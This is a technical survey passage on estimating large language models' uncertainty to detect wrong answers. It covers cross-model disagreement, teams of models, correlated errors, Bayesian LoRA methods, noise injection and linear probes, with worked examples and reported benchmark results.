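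The first term on the right is the negative of the models' average entropy. The second term, including its minus sign, is $H(\bar{p})$, because averaging $p_m(y)$ over the models gives $\bar{p}(y)$. The average divergence is therefore the total entropy minus the average entropy. It is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model, which is how much you would learn about the answer from knowing which model produced it.

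Take a question with two possible answers, Canberra and Sydney, and two models.

| | Probability of Canberra, model A | Probability of Canberra, model B | Average entropy | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, opposite answers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Both undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both confident in Sydney | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

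In the first row, each model has an entropy of only 0.20 nats, but their averaged prediction gives each city a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The difference of 0.49 nats is the mutual information, which comes from the models' disagreement. Two undecided models have the same total entropy but no mutual information. In the last row, both models are confident in the same wrong city, so the mutual information is zero and the total entropy is as low as if both had been confident in Canberra.

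According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Depeweg and colleagues formalised this split in 2018, and Smith and Gal popularised it the same year. Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty because it is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the right model (*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2022). They treat the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

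### A version that needs only text

Training a large language model five times to measure its uncertainty would be too expensive, but different companies have already trained many such models, and anyone can compare their answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses similarities between texts instead of entropies, so its method needs no token probabilities.

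They sample answers from the model under test and from a set of other models. Let $S_{within}$ be the average similarity among the tested model's own answers, and $S_{cross}$ the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. The scores are

$$\underbrace{1 - S_{cross}}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(1 - S_{within})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(S_{within} - S_{cross})}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

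The aleatoric term is the degree score, the average dissimilarity among one model's answers. The epistemic term is the gap between how similar that model's answers are to each other and how similar they are to other models' answers.

Suppose that answers naming the same city have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. If the tested model always answers Sydney, $S_{within}$ is 1 and the degree score is 0. If three of four other models always answer Canberra and one always answers Sydney, $S_{cross}$ is 0.25, so the gap and the total are both 0.75. If all four other models always answer Sydney, the gap and the total are both 0.

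Unlike mutual information, the gap can be negative. If the tested model answers Canberra seven times and Sydney three times, $S_{within}$ is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If the others always answer Canberra, $S_{cross}$ is 0.7 and the gap is −0.12. The total is then 0.30, lower than the degree score of 0.42, because the other models all give the tested model's most common answer. $S_{within}$ cancels out of the total, which depends only on how closely the model's answers match those of other models.

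In theory, one should compare the tested model with an ideal model whose answers follow the true distribution. Since nobody has that model, a set of real ones stands in for it. Hamidieh and colleagues set three conditions:

- The models should cover the range of plausible answers.
- They should be genuinely different, since near copies of the tested model would share its mistakes.
- Each model's weight should reflect its credibility, so equal weights are appropriate only if the models are about equally accurate.

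To meet these conditions, they chose five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They also tried noisy copies of the tested model, an easy way to build an ensemble from one base model, but these generally gave smaller gains.

### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on seven question-answering datasets, the school maths problems of GSM8K, German-to-English translation and the news summaries of XSum. They used 100 prompts from each and had Llama-3-70B mark the answers against references. The judge saw no source text, so even for summaries its marks measure agreement with a reference rather than faithfulness to the article. Both scores used ten answers per prompt, all from the tested model for the degree score and two from each of the five models for the total.

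Averaged over the five tested models, AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation. It rose on the other seven datasets too, though by only 0.02 on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above chance.

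The gains on CoQA and translation are based on very few errors. The models answered 91 to 97% of those prompts correctly, which leaves three to nine wrong answers per model. HotpotQA provides better evidence, with 29 to 42 wrong answers per model.

Kernel language entropy is another single-model method to beat, besides the degree score. For Mistral-7B, the total averaged 0.718 over eight datasets, compared with 0.634 for kernel language entropy and 0.584 for semantic entropy. But kernel language entropy was ahead on three of the eight, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

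By itself, the cross-model term had a worse area under the risk–coverage curve than the degree score on seven of the ten datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, the areas were 0.343 for the cross-model term, 0.254 for the degree score and 0.208 for the total, where lower is better. The formula suggests that this is because the term misses errors where a model is guessing and gives a different wrong answer each time. Those answers resemble neither each other nor the answers of other models, so both similarities are low and the gap between them is small. The degree score and the total both flag these errors.

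The total had the smallest area on all ten datasets, but the benefit at a fixed coverage was modest. When the system declined the most uncertain 20% of questions, using the total instead of the degree score improved accuracy on eight datasets. The largest improvement was on HotpotQA, from 66.2% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell slightly on GSM8K and by two percentage points on TruthfulQA.

In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, even twenty samples from the tested model gave a lower average AUROC (0.77) than one sample from each of the five models (0.89). This comparison is more favourable to the method than the main results are. With ten answers for each score, its gain on TriviaQA is 0.12, compared with 0.04 in the main results.

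Using several models also takes more time or more hardware. In the TriviaQA test, ten answers from one model took 244 seconds on one graphics processor. Two answers from each of five models took 392 seconds, also on one processor, because the program had to load each model in turn. Running the five models in parallel on five processors took about 78 seconds.

### Where disagreement tracks error

Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models was more useful on datasets where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both answered correctly as a share of those that at least one answered correctly. The higher this share was on a dataset, the better the cross-model term separated right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.72. They also measured how much accuracy one would gain over the best single model by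 always picking a correct model when there was one. The larger this gain, the worse the cross-model term did, with a correlation of −0.72. Both correlations are uncertain because they are based on only ten datasets.

Disagreement between models is a good sign of error when a question has one correct answer and most models get it right. Models that answer correctly agree with each other, while models that answer incorrectly can be wrong in many different ways, so their answers scatter. Translation and CoQA fit this pattern.

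On other tasks, correct answers also vary. Two good summaries of the same article may include different facts, and if you ask several models to name a river in France, one may always answer the Loire and another the Rhône. Each model's answers are consistent but differ from the other's, so the cross-model term is high even though every answer is right.

Disagreement can also be misleading when only one model answers correctly. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, at 69%, while Mistral solved 35% of the problems and Gemma 39%. Adding the other models' answers reduced Llama's AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626, because their mistakes made its correct answers look doubtful. Since the models were not equally accurate, weighting them equally did not meet the third condition.

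### Teams of models

Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, pool sampled answers from several models, return the most common one and score it by the semantic entropy of the pool. This is the total entropy from the split above, with each model's probabilities estimated from how often it gives each answer. It therefore rises both when a model's own answers vary and when the models disagree with each other.

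They built teams from 15 models with 6 to 141 billion parameters, tested them on eleven tasks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. Each team generated up to 40 answers per question, divided equally among its members. For comparison, each member generated the same number of answers alone. They measured each model's strength with separate tests on other subjects. In the table below, "strong" teams averaged at least 70% on those tests, and "well matched" teams had a standard deviation of at most five points.

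| Teams | Number of teams | Average change in AUROC compared with best member | Teams that beat their best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well matched | 586 | +1.8% | 92% |
| Strong | 1,580 | +1.2% | 81% |
| Well matched | 928 | +0.9% | 68% |
| Chosen at random | 1,000 | −4.0% | 8% |

The changes are relative, so a gain of 1.8% would raise an AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.815. The best member is a demanding standard, since users often don't know in advance which model will do best on their questions. Every strong, well-matched team had a higher AUROC than its median member, by 5.6% on average. Among random teams, 72% beat their median member.

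Till and colleagues attribute the poor results of weaker teams to models disagreeing with correct answers. Two weak models that guess will raise the entropy even when a strong model is right. A model that is strong on an obscure subject can also be outvoted if the others share a mistake. But near-unanimity was still informative in weak teams. In one example, a team's AUROC was 0.663, below the 0.690 of its best member, yet the team's lowest-entropy answers were correct more often than that member's. Despite its lower AUROC, the team might be the better choice for a system that answers only when almost all the models agree.

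### How often models share errors

Comparing models' answers can't reveal an error that every model makes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On HELM, with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

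Suppose a second model also fails on half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, comparing their answers will miss 30% of the first model's errors. If their wrong answers matched at the chance rate of 33%, the comparison would miss 17%.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. But picking models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports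 that more capable models are more similar, and no single subject in the MMLU-Pro test accounts for the trend.

Some shared errors may come from faults in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on six more. Flawed questions caused some of this agreement.

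Newer models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4. On questions that some models got wrong, those models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus doesn't make answers more reliable.

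That conclusion applies to choosing an answer, but agreement may still help in deciding which answers to trust. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so unanimous answers were correct at least 95% of the time, even if the models chose the same wrong option on all five. However, a system that required unanimity would have answered at most a third of the questions.

Till and colleagues found that stronger teams gained more from comparison, which seems at odds with the rise in shared errors. They suggest that stronger models also repeat their own errors more consistently, though they did not test this directly. If so, single-model scores get worse faster than comparisons between models do. The multiple-choice results also don't show how often models share errors in free text, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

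### The better model could simply answer

If a second model can expose the first one's errors, it might be more useful to have the second model answer the questions. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) raised a related objection to deep ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They compared ensembles of four image classifiers with single larger networks of similar accuracy, and found that the ensemble and the larger network tended to improve on the same images. They concluded that one larger network could provide the same benefits, including better uncertainty estimates. But their networks learned from the same images, while language models from different companies learn from partly different texts, so the result may not apply to them.

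Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, provide evidence on both sides. In their method, the second model doesn't write an answer. It processes the question together with the first model's answer, $\hat{y}$, and the score is how improbable it finds that answer:

$$CMP = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_v(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \right),$$

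where $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each of the $T$ answer tokens. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, so the score is high. (The correct year is 1941.)

On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.595 for the first model's token entropy. Its performance did not depend on how much better the second model was. It worked best for pairs of similarly sized models from different families, which suggests that a difference between the models can matter more than the second model's accuracy. But in the best pair that Gorbett and Jana highlight, where Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B with an AUROC of 0.896, Qwen was right on 72% of the questions and OLMo on 56%, so anyone able to run both would have had more correct answers by using Qwen's instead.

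On TriviaQA, the second model did need to be more accurate than the first. AUROC averaged 0.78 for pairs with a large difference in accuracy and 0.59 for pairs with a small one. When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate, AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own token entropy reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana did not test any pair in which the second model was less accurate than the first.

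They also tried generating an answer with the second model and checking whether the two answers matched. On GSM8K this had an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.728 for semantic entropy with ten samples. However, some pairs used Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, to check models that solved only 24% or 37%. In such cases, comparing an answer with the second model's is close to checking whether it is correct, and the objection that the second model should answer the question itself is right.

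Checking an answer with the stronger model can take less compute than having it write one, because it can process a short answer in one pass instead of generating a long solution. A system can therefore use the stronger model to check every answer and have it write a new one only when the uncertainty score is high. This saving disappears if the stronger model has to generate its own answer to every question for the comparison.

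The other reply is that the stronger model also makes errors that need to be flagged. Hamidieh and colleagues found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters improved error detection for the much stronger Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA. On the same dataset, a helper model less than half the size of Mistral-7B improved detection of Mistral's errors. But weaker helpers can also do harm, as shown by Llama's results on GSM8K and the random teams of Till and colleagues.

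The case for comparing different models is strongest when several are about equally good, or when a better one is too expensive to answer every question. Hamidieh et al. and Till et al. both compared their ensembles with individual members that produced the same number of answers. Neither tested whether an ensemble detects errors better than a stronger model outside it at the same total cost.

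## The case for treating the weights as uncertain

Even with the architecture and training data fixed, many settings of a model's weights may fit the data about equally well and still give different predictions on a new question. Training picks one of these settings, and the resulting model's probabilities don't indicate that others were possible. Bayesians argue that a system should average its predictions over all plausible settings and use the spread of those predictions to measure how much the data leave undetermined.

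### Averaging over the posterior

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights and $D$ for the training data. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of each weight setting after training:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta) \, p(\theta).$$

The prior $p(\theta)$ states which weights are plausible before training, and $p(D \mid \theta)$ measures how well a setting fits the data. The prediction for a question $x$ is then an average over all settings, weighted by the posterior:

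$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta) \, p(\theta \mid D) \, d\theta.$$

If two weight settings fit the data equally well but assign high probability to opposite answers, averaging their predictions gives the two answers similar probability. The mutual information split works as it does for an ensemble, with weight settings in place of models.

Nobody can compute this integral for a large model, because it runs over billions of dimensions and has no closed form. Even if the posterior were Gaussian, its covariance matrix for 7 billion weights would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries.

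Most researchers therefore keep the original weights fixed and treat only a LoRA adapter as uncertain. LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices that fine-tuning adjusts. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains 65,536. With such adapters, Llama-2-7B has about 6 million trainable weights. A full covariance matrix for these would still have $3.6 \times 10^{13}$ entries, so further approximations are necessary.

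### Dropout and LoRA ensembles

The two simplest methods don't compute an explicit posterior. One uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's connections during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. Developers normally disable dropout after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on and run the network several times on the same input, so that each run uses a slightly different network. This needs no extra storage, but each sample requires a separate run.

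A LoRA ensemble consists of several adapters, each trained separately from a different random start. The system stores all of them and averages their predictions. Three adapters take about three times as long to train and to run as one.

### A Gaussian from curvature

The Laplace approximation starts from an adapter that someone has already trained and asks how far its weights could move before the fit got noticeably worse. If the fit worsens quickly in some direction, the data determine the weights well in that direction. If it hardly changes, the data leave them open. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied this idea to LoRA. Their posterior is a Gaussian around the trained weights $\hat\theta$:

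$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, an estimate of the curvature of the fit, and $\lambda$ is the precision (one over the variance) of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. To make $F$ small enough to store, the method ignores links between layers and writes each layer's part as a product of two smaller matrices.

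The next step replaces the network near $\hat\theta$ with a linear function. If $f$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and $J$ for their derivatives with respect to the adapter weights on question $x$, then

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\hat\theta}(x) + J(\theta - \hat\theta), \qquad f_\theta(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\hat\theta}(x), \, J \Sigma J^T\bigr).$$

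The system samples logits from this Gaussian, converts each sample to probabilities and averages them. This avoids running the network once per sample, but requires computing derivatives for every question.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its logit for "true" rather than "false" is $\theta x$, where $x$ is a number that describes the question. The training data are ten questions with $x = 1$, nine of them true, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The best weight is 1.99, which gives "true" a probability of 0.88 when $x = 1$. The curvature is $10 \times 0.88 \times 0.12 \approx 1.06$, so the posterior variance is $1/(1.06 + 0.1) \approx 0.87$.

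For a new question with $x = 1$, averaging lowers the probability only from 0.88 to 0.85. For a question with $x = 3$, unlike anything in training, the logit has a mean of 5.98 and a variance of $3^2 \times 0.87 \approx 7.8$. The single best weight gives "true" a probability of 0.997, while averaging gives 0.964, which makes the estimated chance of error about fourteen times as high. With 1,000 training questions in the same proportions, the posterior variance would be only 0.011, and averaging would barely change the probabilities.

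### Learning the spread during training

Variational methods choose a simple family of distributions $q$ and fit it while the adapter trains. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}[\ln p(D \mid \theta)] - \beta \, KL(q(\theta) \,\|\, p(\theta)).$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the data. The second penalises distributions far from the prior, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, $q$ would tend to shrink to a single point.

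BLoB, by Wang and colleagues, learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $A$. This adds about 1.6 million numbers to the adapter of a 7-billion-parameter model. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, found that far fewer will do. Their method, ScalaBL, places a short random vector $s$ between the two thin matrices:

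$$W = W_0 + B \, \mathrm{diag}(s) \, A.$$

At rank 8, $s$ has eight entries, so each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-7B, this adds 912 numbers in total. The low dimension limits which weight changes the method can represent, but it saves little time because every sample still requires running the network.

Bayesian-LoRA (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lies between these two in size. It learns a distribution over a small matrix for each of $A$ and $B$, nine by nine in the main experiments. Learned projections then expand samples of these matrices to full size. A normalising flow, an invertible function with trainable parameters, allows the distribution to be non-Gaussian.

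Lin and colleagues measured the cost of most of these methods on Llama-2-7B. The figure for ScalaBL's storage comes from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Stored besides one adapter | Sampled for each question | Prediction time, one adapter = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Nothing | 4 patterns of disabled connections | about 4 |
| LoRA ensemble | 2 more adapters | Nothing; all 3 adapters run | about 3 |
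| Laplace-LoRA | About 5 million curvature numbers | Logits | about 4.4 |
| BLoB | A standard deviation for each entry of $A$ | 4 versions of $A$ | about 6.3 |
| ScalaBL | 912 numbers | Versions of $s$ | similar to BLoB |
| Bayesian-LoRA | About 0.4 million numbers | 4 pairs of small matrices | about 2.8 |

Laplace-LoRA can also run out of memory during prediction, as it did with Qwen2.5-32B on an 80-gigabyte processor. Yang and colleagues found that fitting it added only 1 to 5% to the memory that fine-tuning used.

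### Results on multiple choice

The standard tests give a model a question with two to four options and compare the probabilities of the option letters. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on the small version (640 training questions) of WinoGrande, a two-option test of common sense. The first column of results comes from Yang and colleagues and the other two from the ScalaBL paper.

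| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.2% | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 29.4% | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Three LoRA adapters | 24.7% | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 2.1% | 13.3% | out of memory |
| BLoB | – | 7.9% | 7.5% |
| ScalaBL | – | 8.9% | 10.9% |

Llama-2-7B was less confident with Laplace-LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy hardly changed (67.3% versus 67.4%). Laplace-LoRA worked less reliably on the newer Qwen2.5-7B, raising its ECE from 4.2% to 33.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

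Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reached 70.9% accuracy on small WinoGrande with Llama-2-7B, compared with 68.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, and had an ECE of 4.9%. It had the highest accuracy on five of six tests but the lowest ECE on only two. They also trained it with label smoothing, which by itself discourages extreme probabilities, so the results may not be due entirely to the Bayesian part.

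Temperature scaling is a much simpler method that is competitive with Laplace-LoRA. It divides all logits by one number, chosen on held-out questions. On small WinoGrande, Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7B from 30.8% to 12.8%, compared with 7.8% for Laplace-LoRA when both could use held-out questions. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, temperature scaling had the lower ECE, at 4.6% against 7.5%.

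None of this shows better error detection. On WinoGrande, temperature scaling removed more than half of the calibration error. It left AUROC unchanged because, with two options, dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change how answers rank by confidence. The papers' main tables don't report AUROC for the Bayesian methods.

In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) tested the main methods under the same conditions on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and on versions that also accept images. On OpenBookQA, another science test, temperature scaling did about as well as BLoB at every model size. It also matched training-free Bayesianization, which adds as much noise to a trained adapter as possible without reducing accuracy beyond a set tolerance.

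Some researchers argue that many of the usual tests are unsuitable because fine-tuning improves accuracy on them very little. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 91.2% to only 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, but from 38.7% to 84.2% on a new test of predicting a logic circuit's output.

The Bayesian methods did better when data were scarce. With the smallest WinoGrande training sets, they had better uncertainty scores than ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference disappeared as the sets grew. They also helped in active learning, where the model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. The researchers started with ten labelled examples. In each round they added the ten examples the model was most uncertain about and retrained the adapter. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA then assigned higher probabilities to the correct answers in the test set. Samplawski and colleagues recommend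 temperature scaling to anyone who only wants a calibrated classifier and can collect a validation set.

### Results on free text

Hallucination is mostly a problem in free text, where a model composes its answer instead of picking a letter. Lin and colleagues tested Bayesian-LoRA on two kinds of text. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it reduced the ECE of next-token predictions by only about 5% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. On written solutions to competition maths problems, it lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-14B from 12.2% to 5.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 49.8% to 51.1%. Neither test measured whether the most uncertain answers were the wrong ones.

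Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, did use weight uncertainty to decide which free-text answers to give. They train several LoRA adapters with different settings and different resamples of the data, but do not average their predictions. They keep the whole set of distributions, known as a credal set, and record the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives to each answer. The system commits to answer $a$ only if

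$$\min_m p_m(a) > \max_m p_m(b) \quad \text{for every other answer } b.$$

Suppose three adapters give Canberra probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and Sydney 0.15, 0.25 and 0.55. Canberra has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.32, but its lowest probability, 0.4, is below Sydney's highest, 0.55, so the system returns both cities. If the third adapter gave Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.35, the system would return only Canberra. The rule needs no threshold, but the choice of adapters has a similar effect. Adding an adapter can widen the intervals and never narrows them, so it can only make the system more cautious. If all the adapters give Sydney a much higher probability than Canberra, the system returns only Sydney.

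For free text, the method generates candidate answers, uses the adapters to group them by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group. It also adds the probability of the answers it didn't generate to each upper bound, which makes it more cautious when it has left more possibilities unexplored. Manchingal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on CoQA and TriviaQA, with a supporting text for each question. At the same coverage, the system was more accurate than semantic entropy and Laplace-LoRA, by up to 19 percentage points.

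On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to a single answer 73 to 91% of the time and was right on 89 to 98% of those. When the researchers corrupted the supporting text, it sensibly committed less often, but it still did so on 65 to 71% of questions, down from 87 to 92%.

### Cheaper stand-ins

Noise injection avoids the fine-tuning that all these methods require, which takes time and may change the model's answers. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) adds small random numbers to the activations inside layers 20 to 32 of a model, which has roughly the same effect as changing some of its weights. The system generates ten answers, each with different noise, and measures their entropy. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761. The result supports the idea that wrong answers are less stable under small changes to the network.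 But it doesn't show that the noise matches the posterior, because the researchers choose the size of the noise rather than deriving it from the training data.

Small models can also stand in for samples of a large model's weights. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, start from draft models, which some systems already use to propose tokens for a larger model to check. They train several drafts $q_k$ to imitate the large model, each on different data, and split the average distance from the large model's prediction $p_T$ into two parts:

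$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_k KL(q_k \,\|\, p_T) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k KL(q_k \,\|\, \bar{q}) + KL(\bar{q} \,\|\, p_T),$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the drafts' average prediction. The first part is the disagreement among the drafts, and the second is the distance between their average and the large model.

Since the true posterior of Llama-3.1-8B is unknown, Park and colleagues simulated one by adding random noise to the model's weights. Training 3-billion-parameter draft models on separate data reduced the error in estimating this simulated uncertainty from 0.327 to 0.204. The training did not help detect wrong answers on the maths problems of GSM8K, where the AUROC was 0.784 for trained drafts, 0.785 for untrained drafts and 0.782 for noisy versions of the large model. Drafts did reduce computation. Six 1-billion-parameter drafts and one run of the large model took 58% of the computation of three noisy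 runs, with an AUROC of 0.778.

Disagreement within a mixture-of-experts model may not reliably signal errors, even though the model seems to contain an ensemble. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks, called experts, and the layer adds up their outputs. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, measured how similar the active experts' outputs were, treating low similarity as akin to disagreement in an ensemble. On short free-text answers, this score had an average AUROC of 0.717 for Gemma-4-26B but 0.397 for OLMoE-1B-7B, which is worse than chance. The AUROC rose to 0.912 and 0.882, respectively, only when a classifier trained on labelled errors combined many internal measurements.

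One reason to expect this weakness is that experts learn together to produce one summed output, so two experts that do different parts of the work may have very different outputs on a token that the model predicts correctly. The members of a deep ensemble each learn the whole task, so their disagreement shows that the data allow different answers.

### Disagreement that shrinks as models grow

Even a good sample of weight settings may show too little disagreement if each setting already behaves like an ensemble. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) begins with a case where this must happen, in which many networks are divided into groups and the predictions within each group are averaged. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between groups approaches zero.

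Suppose half of all networks give Canberra a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The mutual information is 0.37 nats across single networks, 0.18 across averages of random pairs, and 0.09 across averages of random groups of four. The overall average stays at 0.5 and the total entropy at 0.69 nats. Grouping the networks adds no information about the answer, but it reduces the share of uncertainty that the standard split attributes to the model, rather than to the question, from about 53% to 13%.

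Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network may itself work like an ensemble, because its layers sum the outputs of many units that could act as separate predictors. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. On images of handwritten digits, the mutual information between ten networks fell as Kirsch made them wider, though their accuracy stayed about the same.

Detection does not necessarily get worse when disagreement falls. When Kirsch used disagreement scores to tell digits from pictures of clothing, AUROC improved slightly with model width, even though the average gap in scores between the two kinds of image shrank. But as explicit ensembles of image classifiers grew, they slowly became worse at recognising unfamiliar images. A fixed threshold on mutual information would be risky in both cases, because a value that indicates an unfamiliar input in a small model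 might never occur in a large one.

The proposed remedy is to split the large network back into parts. Kirsch trained masks that select ten different parts of a single wide network, each required to classify the digits well by itself. These parts disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but their averaged prediction was worse for detecting unfamiliar images than the intact network's. For larger image classifiers, Kirsch removed a final averaging step and treated the predictions for different parts of the picture as an ensemble. This improved some measures of selective accuracy but worsened calibration.

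These experiments fit the theory but don't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges, and none of them involved language models. If the theory applies to language models, mutual information will become less useful as they grow, including on questions they can't answer.

### Whether an adapter can reveal gaps in pretraining

Language models learn most of their facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text. A posterior over a LoRA adapter treats the weights from that stage as certain. It measures how far the fine-tuning data determine the adapter, not whether the pretraining text covered a fact.

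In the Laplace formula, the variance of the logits, $J \Sigma J^T$, is large when a question depends on directions in the adapter that the fine-tuning data did not constrain. It can therefore be large for a question that the original model answers well, just because the question is unlike the fine-tuning examples. Conversely, if pretraining left the model assigning a very high probability to Sydney, the plausible adapters may all be too weak to change that, and the variance will have little effect on the final probabilities.

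Tests on unfamiliar subjects give only weak evidence that adapters overcome this problem. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on elementary science questions and then tested it on law, where it was right only 37% of the time. Laplace-LoRA reduced the ECE from 35.2% to 24.7%, but the model remained badly overconfident. Lin and colleagues compared methods that could use held-out questions, and Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 23.9% on law and 17.6% on health. Temperature scaling did slightly better, at 22.7% and 17.4%, although it uses the same correction for every question and cannot identify a particular gap in knowledge. Bayesian-LoRA was better than both on these subjects, at 16.5% and 12.9%, but worse than both on engineering.

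An adapter posterior can therefore be useful when the knowledge comes from fine-tuning, such as when a model is taught a new task from a few hundred examples. For gaps in pretraining, methods that disturb the original weights or activations are more promising, because they can reflect how strongly the model encodes an answer. Noise injection does this, but the amount of noise does not depend on what the pretraining text contained. A strongly encoded error can survive the noise as easily as a correct fact.

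## The case for learning the score from labelled errors

Entropy, disagreement between models and variance over weights all measure something that often accompanies an error. Researchers who favour learned scores instead train a classifier to predict errors directly, using answers labelled right or wrong. The classifier can use any pattern that separates the two groups, so researchers don't have to assume that wrong answers vary from sample to sample or from model to model. It might even recognise confident errors, if they leave some trace in the model's computation and the training data contain enough of them.

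Learned scores require labelled answers. Most also require the model's internal activations, but some classifiers take existing uncertainty scores as input and can work from text alone.

### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and the last layer's hidden states determine the probabilities of the next token. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state. Building one takes five steps:

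1. Have the model answer several hundred questions like those the system will face.
2. Mark each answer, with $y = 1$ for wrong and $y = 0$ for right.
3. Store the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer.
4. Rescale each entry of $h$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training answers, which gives $\tilde{h}$, and fit a logistic regression.
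5. Choose a threshold on answers that played no part in the fitting.

The logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability of error:

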